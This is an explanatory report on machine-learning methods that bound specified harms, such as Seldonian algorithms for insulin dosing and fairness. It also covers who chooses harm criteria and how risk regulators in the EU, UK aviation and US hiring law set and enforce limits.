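# Machine-learning systems built to avoid specified harms: who sets the harm criteria, and how regulators can check and enforce safety claims

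## What does it mean to build a learning system that avoids a specified harm?

A learning-based decision system makes or recommends decisions using a rule that a computer has fitted to data, whereas older software followed rules that people wrote by hand. Such systems influence who gets a loan or a job, how long people spend in prison and which treatments patients receive in intensive care, according to UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a plain-language guide by researchers in the field. Most of these systems are trained to perform well on average. Some researchers instead build systems to meet a stated limit on harm, such as "with 95% confidence, this insulin-dosing policy does not increase low blood sugar". Somebody has to choose the harm, an outsider has to be able to check the claim, and some authority has to act if the claim is false. All three tasks depend on what the limit means mathematically.

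People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin and inject it before meals. A bolus calculator, which may be a phone app or part of an insulin pump, works out the dose. A simple version adds two terms:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR

CF, the correction factor, is the drop in blood sugar that one unit of insulin produces. CR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit covers. Both differ from person to person, and a doctor can only estimate them at first. A learning calculator tries different values within a range set by the doctor, records blood sugar through each day and searches the records for better settings. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which does damage in the long run, but too much is more dangerous because it causes hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma and death.

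### Why a single score is not enough

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) uses this calculator to show a gap in ordinary training. Ordinary training takes a set Θ of possible systems and picks the system θ with the highest score f(θ), as estimated from data. The calculator's score falls with the squared distance of each minute's blood sugar from a target of 108 mg/dL, and low readings are penalised twice as heavily as high ones. This discourages low blood sugar but does not prohibit it.

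A doctor who wants to forbid any increase in low blood sugar cannot reliably do so by making the penalty heavier. The weight on the penalty sets how much low blood sugar counts against everything else, in units that mean little to a doctor, and finding a weight that works takes data analysis that she is not trained to do. Even with a good weight, a setting can look better on thirty days of records by chance and be worse for the patient. She could remove the dangerous settings from Θ beforehand only if she already knew which ones were dangerous for this patient, and then she would hardly need a learning system.

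The problem can also arise without biased data or a careless user. Thomas and colleagues construct a hiring example with two equally large groups, A and B, whose true aptitudes average +1 and −1. Each applicant's résumé score equals aptitude plus random noise, and the best-fitting line predicts an aptitude of two-thirds of that score. The predictions average 0.67 for group A and −0.67 for group B, so the line underrates A by a third of a point and overrates B by a third. That is a gap of 0.67 on a scale that runs roughly from −3 to 3. Minimising squared error produces this gap even though the line never uses group membership, and an infinite amount of data would not close it.

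### The Seldonian constraint

The proposal of Thomas and colleagues is to state the prohibition separately from the score, as a requirement on the training method itself. They call a method that meets the requirement Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* who reasons about the future in probabilities. The requirement is:

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

- D is the data. It counts as random, because another set of patients or another month of records would have come out differently.
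- a is the training algorithm, and a(D) is the system that it returns when it runs on D.
- g is the harm measure, a number computed from a system's behaviour and set up so that a value above zero means the behaviour is unacceptable.
- δ is the error allowance, the accepted probability that the method returns a system which breaks the limit.

The randomness is only in the data, and any particular system either breaks the limit or does not. If a developer repeated the whole process many times, with fresh data and fresh training each time, at most about 100δ percent of the repetitions should produce an unacceptable system. The method searches for the best score it can reach within that requirement. A developer can impose several requirements at once, each with its own g and δ.

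Whoever sets g does not need to know its value for any system. For the insulin calculator, a medical researcher only has to look at blood-sugar traces and mark those that dip too low. g is then the average harm under the new settings minus the average harm under the old ones. In the grades experiment described below, the user could type in a formula.

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), which first set out the framework, settles for a probability on the grounds that nobody can in general guarantee that undesirable behaviour will never occur. The UMass Amherst guide says that a system that had to be certain could never act. No dosing policy, for example, completely rules out hypoglycaemia.

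### How much harm, and how often the method may be wrong

The constraint contains a second number that the formula hides. In most applications some harm is unavoidable, so g takes the form

g(θ) = (harm caused by θ) − τ

where τ, the tolerance, is the highest rate or amount of harm that anyone is prepared to accept. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies tumours as benign or malignant. A hospital might accept a system that calls a malignant tumour benign with a probability of at most 0.1%. That is τ. It might also accept a 5% chance that training returns a network that misses more tumours than this. That is δ. Lowering δ to 1% makes it less likely that the hospital receives a bad network and does nothing to the number of missed tumours that it tolerates in a good one.

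The two numbers are easy to confuse because both are small and both sound like the chance that something goes wrong. If a claim gives "95% confidence" but no tolerance, readers can't tell how many people the system may harm. A full harm criterion therefore has a harm measure, a tolerance, and a description of the people and conditions it covers. Choosing these requires judgments of value as well as fact. In the insulin example, the criterion only forbids an increase in harm, so the tolerance is whatever the patient already experiences. That is weak protection for a patient whose current settings cause frequent lows.

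### From data to a tested system

The basic Seldonian algorithm first splits the data. The published version uses 20% to choose a system and 80% to test it. In a step called candidate selection, the algorithm uses the smaller part to search for one system that scores well and looks likely to pass the test. Searching through many systems favours those that happened to do well on this sample, so one version compensates by doubling its estimate of the safety margin the test will require.

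The safety test then runs the candidate on the larger part of the data. It averages the observed harm, adds a margin for sampling error and compares the result with the tolerance. For a harm that is either present or absent in each of m independent cases, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that holds for any distribution of bounded data, gives the margin as

√( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

If ten of 1,000 test cases are harmful, the observed rate is 1%. With δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points and the upper bound is 4.9%, so the candidate passes at a tolerance of 5%. With δ = 0.01, the margin grows to 4.8 points and the bound rises to 5.8%, so the same candidate fails. It also fails if δ stays at 0.05 and the tolerance drops to 4%.

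The guarantee holds because an unacceptable system has a true g above zero, but can pass only if the computed upper bound on g is zero or less. The bound would then have to be below the true value, and by Hoeffding's inequality the probability of that is at most δ. This is true however the candidate was found, as long as the search did not use the test data.

When the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found". This happens when there are too few data for the required confidence, or when the user has asked for the impossible, such as meeting two definitions of fairness that no system can satisfy together. The result is harmless only where there is a fallback to use instead of the new system, such as the doctor's existing settings. Thomas and colleagues concede that their formulation may not be viable where a new decision has to be made regardless. They also note that an algorithm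 that always returned "no solution found" would satisfy the constraint.

The δ in a safety claim covers every run of the method, including runs that return nothing. If a method with δ = 0.05 returns a system in only one run out of ten, up to half of the systems it returns could break the limit and the guarantee would still hold.

The other practical difficulty is the amount of data required. In the hiring example, with a permitted gap of 0.1, the version based on Hoeffding's inequality needed around 300,000 applicants before it returned a system more than half the time. A version based on Student's t-test needed about 10,000. The t-test needs less data because it assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is nearly but not exactly true of large samples. Thomas and colleagues call methods that rely on such assumptions quasi-Seldonian, and they ask researchers to state the assumptions.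 Most of their main results come from quasi-Seldonian methods, so the "95%" in those results is approximate.

### What the experiments found

The first experiment used records of 43,303 university students in Brazil to predict each student's average grade over three semesters, on a four-point scale, from nine entrance exams. Thomas and colleagues defined the harm as a gap between the average prediction errors for men and for women. Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) all predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women on average, with gaps of 0.27 to 0.28 grade points. The quasi-Seldonian versions, set to a tolerance of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, reduced the gap to between 0.01 and 0.03, but their overall error was slightly higher. A conventional penalty barely reduced the gap at one weight (to 0.26). At ten times that weight, the average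 gap fell to 0.04, but the gap still exceeded the 0.05 limit too often.

These figures are good evidence that the method can keep a chosen gap small on real data, but weaker evidence about the error allowance, δ. For each student, the researchers trained on all the others and then predicted the one left out, so any two of the 43,303 training sets were almost identical. Their next experiment tests δ better. This time the task was to predict whether a student's average would reach 3.0, and the researchers drew 250 fresh samples at each of many sample sizes. They ran the experiment under five definitions of fairness, each with δ = 0.05.

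| Definition | What the test compares between men and women | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Ratio of the shares predicted to reach 3.0 | At least 0.80 |
| Demographic parity | Difference between those shares | 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | Difference in false negative rates | 0.20 |
| Predictive equality | Difference in false positive rates | 0.20 |
| Equalized odds | Both error rates together | 0.35 |

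The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials under every definition. Two established fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each broke it under at least one definition. The comparison is partly unfair to them because neither was designed for all five definitions, but both also returned unfair classifiers from small samples under definitions they do support. In exchange for their reliability, the Seldonian algorithms often returned no classifier when they had little data, and some classifiers they did return were less accurate. The limits were illustrative, and a classifier can pass the equal-opportunity test while wrongly classifying 30% of capable women and 10% of capable men as not capable.

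Thomas, quoted in UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, argues that users should pick the definition of fairness that suits their application, and points to a paper that lists 21 of them.

Thomas and colleagues ran the diabetes experiment entirely in software, using a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials, and concentrated on one simulated adult. The simulated doctor supplied a range for CR and CF that included some dangerous values. The algorithm could keep that range or narrow it to one of 27 preset parts. Because there were so few options, it could test them all at once without splitting the data, and it made each test stricter to account for the number of tests. To judge options that nobody had tried on their own, it reweighted past days so that days whose settings fell within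 an option counted towards it.

Across 200 trials, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never moved to settings that increased low blood sugar. An otherwise similar algorithm without the constraint often did, even though its score penalised low blood sugar. The constrained algorithm sometimes found an improvement after one month of data and always did after five. This delay was a small disadvantage, because the unconstrained algorithm needed about 75 days of data before 95% of its choices were safe, and the constrained one began to return solutions frequently at about the same point. In further runs, with 32 trials for each of the simulator's ten adults, the results also stayed well below the 5% limit.

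However, high blood sugar increased, and no constraint had forbidden this. When the researchers replaced the constraint with one forbidding more time with high blood sugar, the algorithm returned "no solution found" in every trial. They confirmed that this was correct: each of the 27 options either increased that time or lowered the overall score. The algorithm enforced whichever limit it was given, but for this patient and this range of settings, reducing one harm increased the other. Thomas and colleagues say that neither the algorithm nor the simple dosing rule is ready for patients.

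### Later methods and a different kind of guarantee

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) have since applied the same test to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They adapt a common way of training chatbots, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. They train one such preference model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. Their g is the average harm score of the chatbot's answers minus τ, and they run the safety test on held-out prompts. With δ = 0.1 and a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model, they saw no failures in 30 trials. That is barely enough to put the true failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence, and only if the trials count as independent, which is uncertain because their data were resampled from a single pool.

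This guarantee is narrower than it sounds. It limits the average harm score, so a system can meet it and still give a few very harmful answers among many harmless ones. The harm model assigns that score, which may not match what people would call harm. Comparisons between pairs of answers determine only the differences between scores, so a tolerance of zero has no natural meaning until somebody works out which answers should score zero. The proof also assumes that users keep sending the same kind of prompts as in training. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail when people rephrase requests to get around the safeguards.

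*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead covers the case where a developer already has an old policy with acceptable risk and a new one that performs better but is untested. The method blends the two by dividing each possible action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and capping that ratio at a number β. Raising β from near zero to a very large value moves the blend from the old policy to the new one. The method raises β step by step, uses data from the old policy to estimate the risk of each blend, and stops before the estimate plus a margin exceeds the tolerance. In a synthetic sequence-design test modelled on protein engineering, more than 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals ended up unusable. The method kept that share under control, and moderate limits led to slightly better designs, probably because fewer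 trials were wasted. Those limits still allowed more than 60% of proposals to fail, which is tolerable for candidate molecules in a computer but would not be for insulin doses.

The conformal guarantee keeps the expected harm of the deployed policy at or below the tolerance, give or take a term that depends on how much the choice of β would shift if one data point changed. It has no separate δ. If the tolerance is 5%, and half of all training runs produce systems with a harm rate of 9% while the other half produce systems with 1%, the average is 5% and the conformal guarantee holds. A Seldonian guarantee with δ = 0.05 fails badly, because half the systems exceed the limit. If instead 95% of runs produce systems with a rate of 4.9% and the remaining 5% produce systems with a rate of 60%, the Seldonian guarantee holds, but the average of 7.7% is too high. Prinster and colleagues accept that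 neither kind of guarantee is stronger in every case. They see the main advantage of their method as its ability to make an existing unsafe policy safe enough to use, whereas a Seldonian algorithm can only certify or withhold the system it has produced.

The Seldonian form seems more useful to someone who buys or regulates a single system, because an average over systems that were never deployed gives little assurance to the people affected by the one that was. Some recent work specifies both a confidence level and a tolerance. *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for building control policies, aims for a confidence of at least 1 − δ that the probability of a safety violation, or of performance below a declared minimum, is at most the tolerance ε. The tolerance is also written as ε in the grades experiment, but as τ in the chatbot work and α in the conformal work.

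### The people the formula leaves out

Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not give machines "a notion of morality or human-like values" or prevent "undesirable behavior that the user never considered". Someone has to think of the harm first and write it down. The guarantee also applies only to the population, inputs and setting it was made for, and may no longer hold if they change.

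In their papers, a designer builds the algorithm and a user tells it what to avoid. The framework is meant to move the statistical work from the user to the designer, and it does that well. But the user in the insulin example is a medical researcher, and the person who receives the injections does not choose g, τ or δ.

Outside the laboratory, more parties are involved. The developer is the organisation that builds the system, and the deployer is the one that uses it on people. A hospital that buys a dosing tool is a deployer, while a bank that trains and uses its own credit model is both. Either may make a safety claim, which is a statement that the system meets a harm criterion. The affected person is the patient, applicant or borrower the system is used on, who may not know that it was used. An auditor examines the claim, and the examination counts as a third-party audit only if the auditor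 neither built nor uses the system. The regulator is the public authority that can demand evidence for the claim, set its own requirements and order a system off the market.

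## Which parts of a harm criterion are value judgments?

Somebody had to decide every part of the insulin calculator's harm criterion, even though it looks like a technical specification. Data can show how often a patient's blood sugar falls too low under given settings, but it takes a value judgment to decide how often is too often, or how many hours of high blood sugar to accept in order to avoid one low. The table lists the choices made in the published experiment alongside others that a sensible doctor or patient might have preferred.

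| Part of the criterion | Choice in the insulin experiment | Another defensible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Harm measure | Low blood sugar, with dangerous lows weighted heavily | Time with high blood sugar |
| People and conditions counted | One patient, averaged over days | The same patient, nights only |
| Baseline | The patient's present settings | A fixed rate of lows |
| Response to a failed test | Keep the present settings | Send the patient to a specialist |
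| Error allowance | 5% | 0.1% |
| Tolerance | No increase | A small increase, if high blood sugar falls a lot |

### Choosing the harm: the fairness conflict

The choice of harm measure is hardest when several measures seem right and no system can satisfy them all. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had not reoffended, COMPAS had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

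Both were right, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. Her argument uses four numbers for each group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- The miss rate is the share of reoffenders that the tool fails to flag.
- The false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders that it flags.

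For any tool and any group, simple counting ties them together:

false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

If a tool has a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20% in two groups that reoffend at different rates, its false-positive rates will differ. In a group of 1,000 people where 500 reoffend, the tool catches 400 of them. Those 400 are 80% of everyone it flags, so it also flags 100 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false-positive rate of 20%. In a group of 1,000 where 200 reoffend, it catches 160 of them and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800, a rate of 5%. Someone could insist on equal false-positive rates, but then the precision or the miss rate would have to differ between the groups.

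| Held equal in both groups | 50% group | 20% group |
|---|---|---|
| Precision 80%, miss rate 20% | False-positive rate 20% | False-positive rate 5% |
| Miss rate 20%, false-positive rate 20% | Precision 80% | Precision 50% |
| Precision 80%, false-positive rate 5% | Miss rate 80% | Miss rate 20% |

If base rates differ between groups, a tool can have equal precision, equal miss rates and equal false-positive rates only if it never flags anyone wrongly. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal precision and equal miss rates, this difference alone would make the false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The base rates also partly reflect whom the police arrest, because ProPublica counted new arrests, since nobody can observe all new crimes.

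Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for tools that give each person a probability instead of a flag. It covers three conditions. First, scores should match outcomes within each group, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend. Second, people who do not reoffend should have the same average score in both groups. Third, people who do reoffend should also have the same average score in both groups. A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts every outcome perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even a tool that nearly meets all three needs nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, so replacing the tool with a judge does not avoid it.

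The conflict arises from requiring equality on each measure, so a criterion that permits large enough gaps can avoid it. The false-positive rates in the worked example differ by 15 percentage points, which would have been within the 20-point limit in Thomas and colleagues' grades experiment. Whoever sets the permitted gap therefore has as much say as whoever picks the measure.

Which equality matters depends partly on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova considers a sentencing rule that gives flagged defendants the longest sentence in a range and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average sentences differ by the gap in false-positive rates times the width of the range. With a 15-point gap and a 20-month range, such people in the 50% group get sentences three months longer on average. If flagged people get help instead of punishment,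 the same gap may favour the group with more false positives.

However, there are good arguments against relying on the false-positive rate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that the rate depends heavily on who is in the group. Suppose the police bring 500 more low-risk members of the 50% group to court, and the tool correctly flags none of them. It wrongly flags the same 100 people, but out of 1,000 instead of 500, so the rate drops from 20% to 10% although nobody is better off. Making predictions worse for one group can also lower its rate, and people then stay in jail by chance rather than because they are especially dangerous. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, also rejects equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness.

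Using different cut-offs for different groups also has drawbacks. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), two groups have reoffending rates of 50% and 30%. When the tool flags everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, it wrongly flags 26.7% of non-reoffenders in the 50% group and 9.3% in the 30% group. Lowering the 30% group's cut-off to 30% brings its false-positive rate to 26.9% and its miss rate to 26.6%, both close to those of the other group. But the tool then flags some people in the 30% group who would not be flagged at the same risk in the other group, and by Chouldechova's identity its precision in the 30% group falls from 68.5% to about 54%.

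### Who counts

An average can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a dosing tool causes dangerously low blood sugar in 1% of 9,500 patients and in 15% of another 500. The overall rate is 1.7%, so the tool meets a 2% limit even though patients in the smaller group face fifteen times the risk of everyone else. The tool would also satisfy a Seldonian constraint on the average, because the low risk to most patients offsets the high risk to the rest.

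Comparing only a few broad groups may miss disparities within them. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) checked every combination of race, sex and age group in COMPAS records for 6,781 defendants, looking for false-positive rates at least 5% above the average. It traced the disparity among African-American defendants to the younger ones. A comparison by race alone misses this because it averages younger and older defendants together. Someone still had to choose the three characteristics and the 5% threshold, and dividing people into smaller groups leaves less data on each.

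Another approach starts with the person who is worst off. Under *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, inspectors consider the individual risk to hypothetical people at greatest risk, including those who live near a site. If a safety measure shifts risk onto other people, their added risk counts against the measure. A limit on the risk to any one person protects minorities much better than a limit on average risk, but it can block a system that would help nearly everyone.

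### Compared with what?

The insulin constraint compares new settings with the patient's present ones. Suppose new settings would cut Anna's time with low blood sugar from 8% of the day to 6%, but raise Ben's from 1% to 3%. If the rule is "no worse than the present treatment", Anna gets her new settings and Ben does not. If the rule is a fixed limit of 4%, Ben gets his, although they would triple his time with low blood sugar, and Anna stays at 8% because 6% is over the limit.

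Neither rule is obviously right. A fixed limit ignores what the patient has to lose, and a developer can make a relative limit easy to meet by choosing a poor baseline. If later versions only have to match Anna's original settings, a second update could return her to 8% and still pass.

Anna's case also shows that refusing to act can do harm. Most criteria count only the harm that the new system causes and omit the harm of keeping the old one unless somebody adds it. In criminal justice, Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a future offender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as wrongly flagging someone. If a tool's probabilities are accurate, flagging anybody whose risk exceeds 1/(1 + ratio) gives the lowest expected cost. The cut-off is 28% for a ratio of 2.6 and 6% for a ratio of 15. A defendant with a 10% risk would be released under the lower ratio but might be jailed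 under the higher one, so choosing a ratio means judging how much that person's liberty is worth.

### How sure to be

Choosing the error allowance, δ, involves a value judgment, even though δ looks the most statistical of the six parts. An allowance of 5% is common in scientific papers, but what suits one trained system may be far too loose when a company trains many. If a company trains a separate calculator for each of 10,000 patients with δ = 0.05, it may produce up to 500 unacceptable calculators on average and still keep its promise.

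Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that how much proof we need depends on what is at stake. Someone who has checked that a revolver is empty may say they know it is unloaded, and still sensibly refuse to let anyone point it at their head and pull the trigger. Scientists deliberately set such practical consequences aside when deciding what to accept, so that their results can serve many purposes. A regulator that uses the same standard of proof ignores early signs of danger that fall short of it.

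Who bears the burden of proof also matters. Hansson imagines three chemicals, each of which causes five extra cancers per 1,000 people exposed. One causes a liver cancer that hardly anyone gets otherwise, so doctors can identify the victims. Another raises leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5%, which is statistically detectable, though nobody can tell which patients it made ill. The third raises lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%, and random variation hides the increase completely. A rule that permits a product until somebody demonstrates harm would allow the third chemical. The Seldonian safety test instead puts the burden of proof on the new system, which is safer when the fallback is good but has greater drawbacks when it is bad.

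### How much harm is acceptable?

Even mature safety regulators disagree about how much risk to tolerate. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, reports that US nuclear operators must show a risk of core damage below one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and a risk of a large radioactive release below one in a million. France sets a stricter limit on reactor failure, and Britain relies less on fixed numbers and judges each site separately. The physics of reactors is the same in all three countries, so the differences must come largely from what risk each country will accept and how it prefers to regulate.

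One way to find an acceptable level of risk is to look at the risks people already run. In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr argued that society had reached acceptable balances of benefit and accidental death by trial and error, and that historical records could reveal them. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones with similar benefits. On that view, a credit or bail tool should face a far stricter limit than an app people choose to use. Otway and Cohen re-examined his numbers in *Revealed Preferences*, but the main problem would remain even with better numbers. People put up with many risks because they do not know about them or have no alternative, so decades of unfair rejection by lenders do not show that the rejected group accepted such treatment.

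In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a 1980 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (published as a book in 1981), Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues argue that people accept options rather than risks, and that every option has benefits and alternatives as well as a risk. This is a problem for any numerical limit on risk meant to apply everywhere. A rate of dosing errors that is intolerable in a hospital full of specialists may be worth accepting where the alternative is no treatment.

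Researchers can instead ask people what risks they would accept. Surveys nearly forty years apart found almost the same ranking of risks in the United States, with dread and uncertainty explaining much of it. These opinions therefore seem stable, but they can still be mistaken. *Risk within reason* argues that society gives too much weight to vivid but unlikely dangers, such as terrorism or traces of carcinogens, and too little to cars and diet. Regulators who base tolerances on surveys could spend a great deal on preventing the harm that frightens people most and neglect a larger one.

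Cost-benefit analysis converts harms and benefits into one unit, usually money, and selects the option with the best total. It forces people to state trade-offs that they would otherwise make without noticing. Its most serious weakness is that the total doesn't show who gains and who loses. As the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* explains, a large enough advantage to one person can then justify any disadvantage to another, and it makes no difference whether people take a risk themselves or impose it on others. A hiring tool could pass because it saves employers more than it costs the applicants it wrongly rejects.

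British safety law sets a stricter test. Employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In a 1949 case against the National Coal Board, the Court of Appeal explained that an owner may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A precaution can therefore be compulsory even when its costs exceed its benefits. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

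HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major industrial hazards, divides risks into three bands. Operators must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. A risk in the middle band is tolerable if the operator shows that it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and a low risk usually needs only up-to-date good practice. Under this approach, a learning system with a harm rate of 1% would meet a tolerance τ of 2% but still fail if a cheap safeguard could halve its errors.

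Bampton (2025) notes that the guidelines require the disproportion to be gross in every case but do not define "gross", and that they suggest looking at what others did in comparable circumstances. That works for boilers, but there may be no comparable circumstances for a new kind of AI system. HSE says that no simple formula exists. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing the guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of its tolerability framework.

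A rights-based view rejects this weighing because it holds that some harms wrong the person who suffers them, and that no benefit to others makes up for that. This fits many people's sense that nobody should go to jail to improve a statistic. But it is hard to say how small a probability of harm still violates a right, a problem the philosopher Robert Nozick raised. If every small risk did, driving, prescribing drugs and lending money would all be forbidden. One reply is that a fair system of risk-taking may override the right, provided that it benefits each person exposed to the risk. A bail tool would have difficulty meeting this condition, because its benefits go mostly to people other than the defendant.

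These theories do not agree on a number, and most need further judgments to produce one. ALARP seems the most useful for regulators because it requires continued checks on whether a system could be safer. But without an upper limit on the risk to any individual, it becomes ordinary cost-benefit analysis weighted toward safety.

### What experts can and cannot settle

Experts on fairness do not claim to have settled these choices. Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that they are not recommending how to resolve the conflict, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. There is still a serious case for leaving the choices to technical experts, because the public misjudges some risks and few people can tell a tolerance from an error allowance. But even factual descriptions of risk involve values. According to the National Academies in the United States,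 judgments pervade any understanding of risk, and a description of a risk from only one perspective will not serve people with a different one.

Hansson argues that for a layperson, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk, so a layperson can reasonably want a stricter limit than the experts recommend.

Experts can identify which choices are possible and what trade-offs they involve. Mathematicians found that three attractive definitions of fairness usually conflict, which public debate would not have revealed. Engineers can sometimes reduce a conflict by building a more accurate tool. Analysts can also estimate the trade-offs of a constraint. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 finding that a fairness constraint reduces accuracy only slightly when group membership adds little predictive information to what the tool already uses, but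 substantially when it adds a lot.

The error allowance, δ, is also a value judgment. By Hoeffding's inequality, reducing δ from 5% to 1% takes about 54% more data for the same margin, which could keep an insulin patient on the present settings for extra months. A statistician can calculate the delay, but not whether the added confidence is worth it to a patient who often has low blood sugar now.

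## Who sets the harm criteria today?

Who sets the harm criteria depends on the product. Aviation regulators specify how rare catastrophic aircraft failures must be. Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the maker of a hiring or credit tool decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. The companies that build the largest AI models mostly set their own limits.

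Levy and Perl (2026) point out in *Bounding the Black Box* that the AI Act, the US government's voluntary risk framework and the Council of Europe's AI convention do not put a number on acceptable risk. These are general instruments, and some rules for particular products do contain numbers.

### Practices that legislatures forbid

Article 5 of the AI Act lists practices for which nobody may sell or use AI systems in the EU. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, banned eight of them in the original law. These eight include emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and scraping face images from the internet to build recognition databases. Nobody has to decide how much of a practice like these to tolerate, because a system either engages in it or does not.

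Other bans set their thresholds in words. The Act prohibits manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm", and it gives no figure for "significant" or "likely". It bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime only when the prediction is based "solely" on profiling or personality traits, so a tool that also uses a person's criminal record, as COMPAS does, may fall outside the ban.

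A further ban, on "nudification" apps, began to apply on 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the ban's text, which covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

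If such material is the system's intended purpose, the provider (the Act's word for the developer) breaks the law simply by putting the system on the market. The rule for general image generators is less definite. A provider breaks it if two things are true:

- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

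The Act sets no acceptable failure rate. If an image generator refuses 999 out of every 1,000 such requests, its provider has to guess whether the safeguard is reliable enough, and a regulator or court may later disagree. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material.

### Numbers and tests that regulators set

US and European rules for large aeroplanes require any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". The regulators' guidance translates this into an average probability of about 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight hour. The number goes back to accident records. Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes used to happen about once per million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems accounted for about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. They then assumed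 that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, a figure that the European guidance openly calls arbitrary, and divided the allowance equally:

10⁻⁷ per hour / 100 failures = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each failure

The tolerance therefore applies to each kind of failure, and the total risk depends on how many kinds there are. In a fleet that flies three million hours a year, a given kind of failure exactly at the limit would occur about once in 330 years on average. If all 100 kinds were at the limit, a catastrophic failure of some kind would occur about every three years.

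Levy and Perl take the aviation figure as proof that complex systems can have verifiable numerical limits. The figure supports this claim less strongly for learning systems than it appears to, because regulators do not ask makers to measure a failure rate for software. They require a stricter development process for software whose faults would be more dangerous, and developers must trace each requirement through to code and tests. This tracing is hard to apply to a trained network because nobody writes its rule line by line. Levy and Perl report that EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, has set up a working group to find a way to certify neural networks.

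In US hiring, the best-known test is the four-fifths rule. Four federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, after publishing a draft for comment and holding a hearing. The agencies generally treat a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group that is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate as evidence of adverse impact. Advisers to California's employment agency had chosen the 80% figure in the early 1970s as a compromise between those who wanted 70% and those who wanted 90%.

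Because the test uses a ratio, it can flag a small gap in hiring rates and pass a large one. An employer that hires 2% of male applicants and 1.5% of female applicants has a ratio of 0.75 and fails, although the rates differ by only half a percentage point. An employer that hires 60% of male applicants and 50% of female applicants has a ratio of 0.83 and passes, although the rates differ by ten percentage points.

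Failing the test does not by itself make a hiring tool illegal, because the employer can defend the tool by showing that it measures something the job requires. Under the guidelines, agencies can also act against a tool that passes if it produces smaller differences that are significant in both statistical and practical terms. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, but the order did not change the Civil Rights Act, and applicants can still sue under it.

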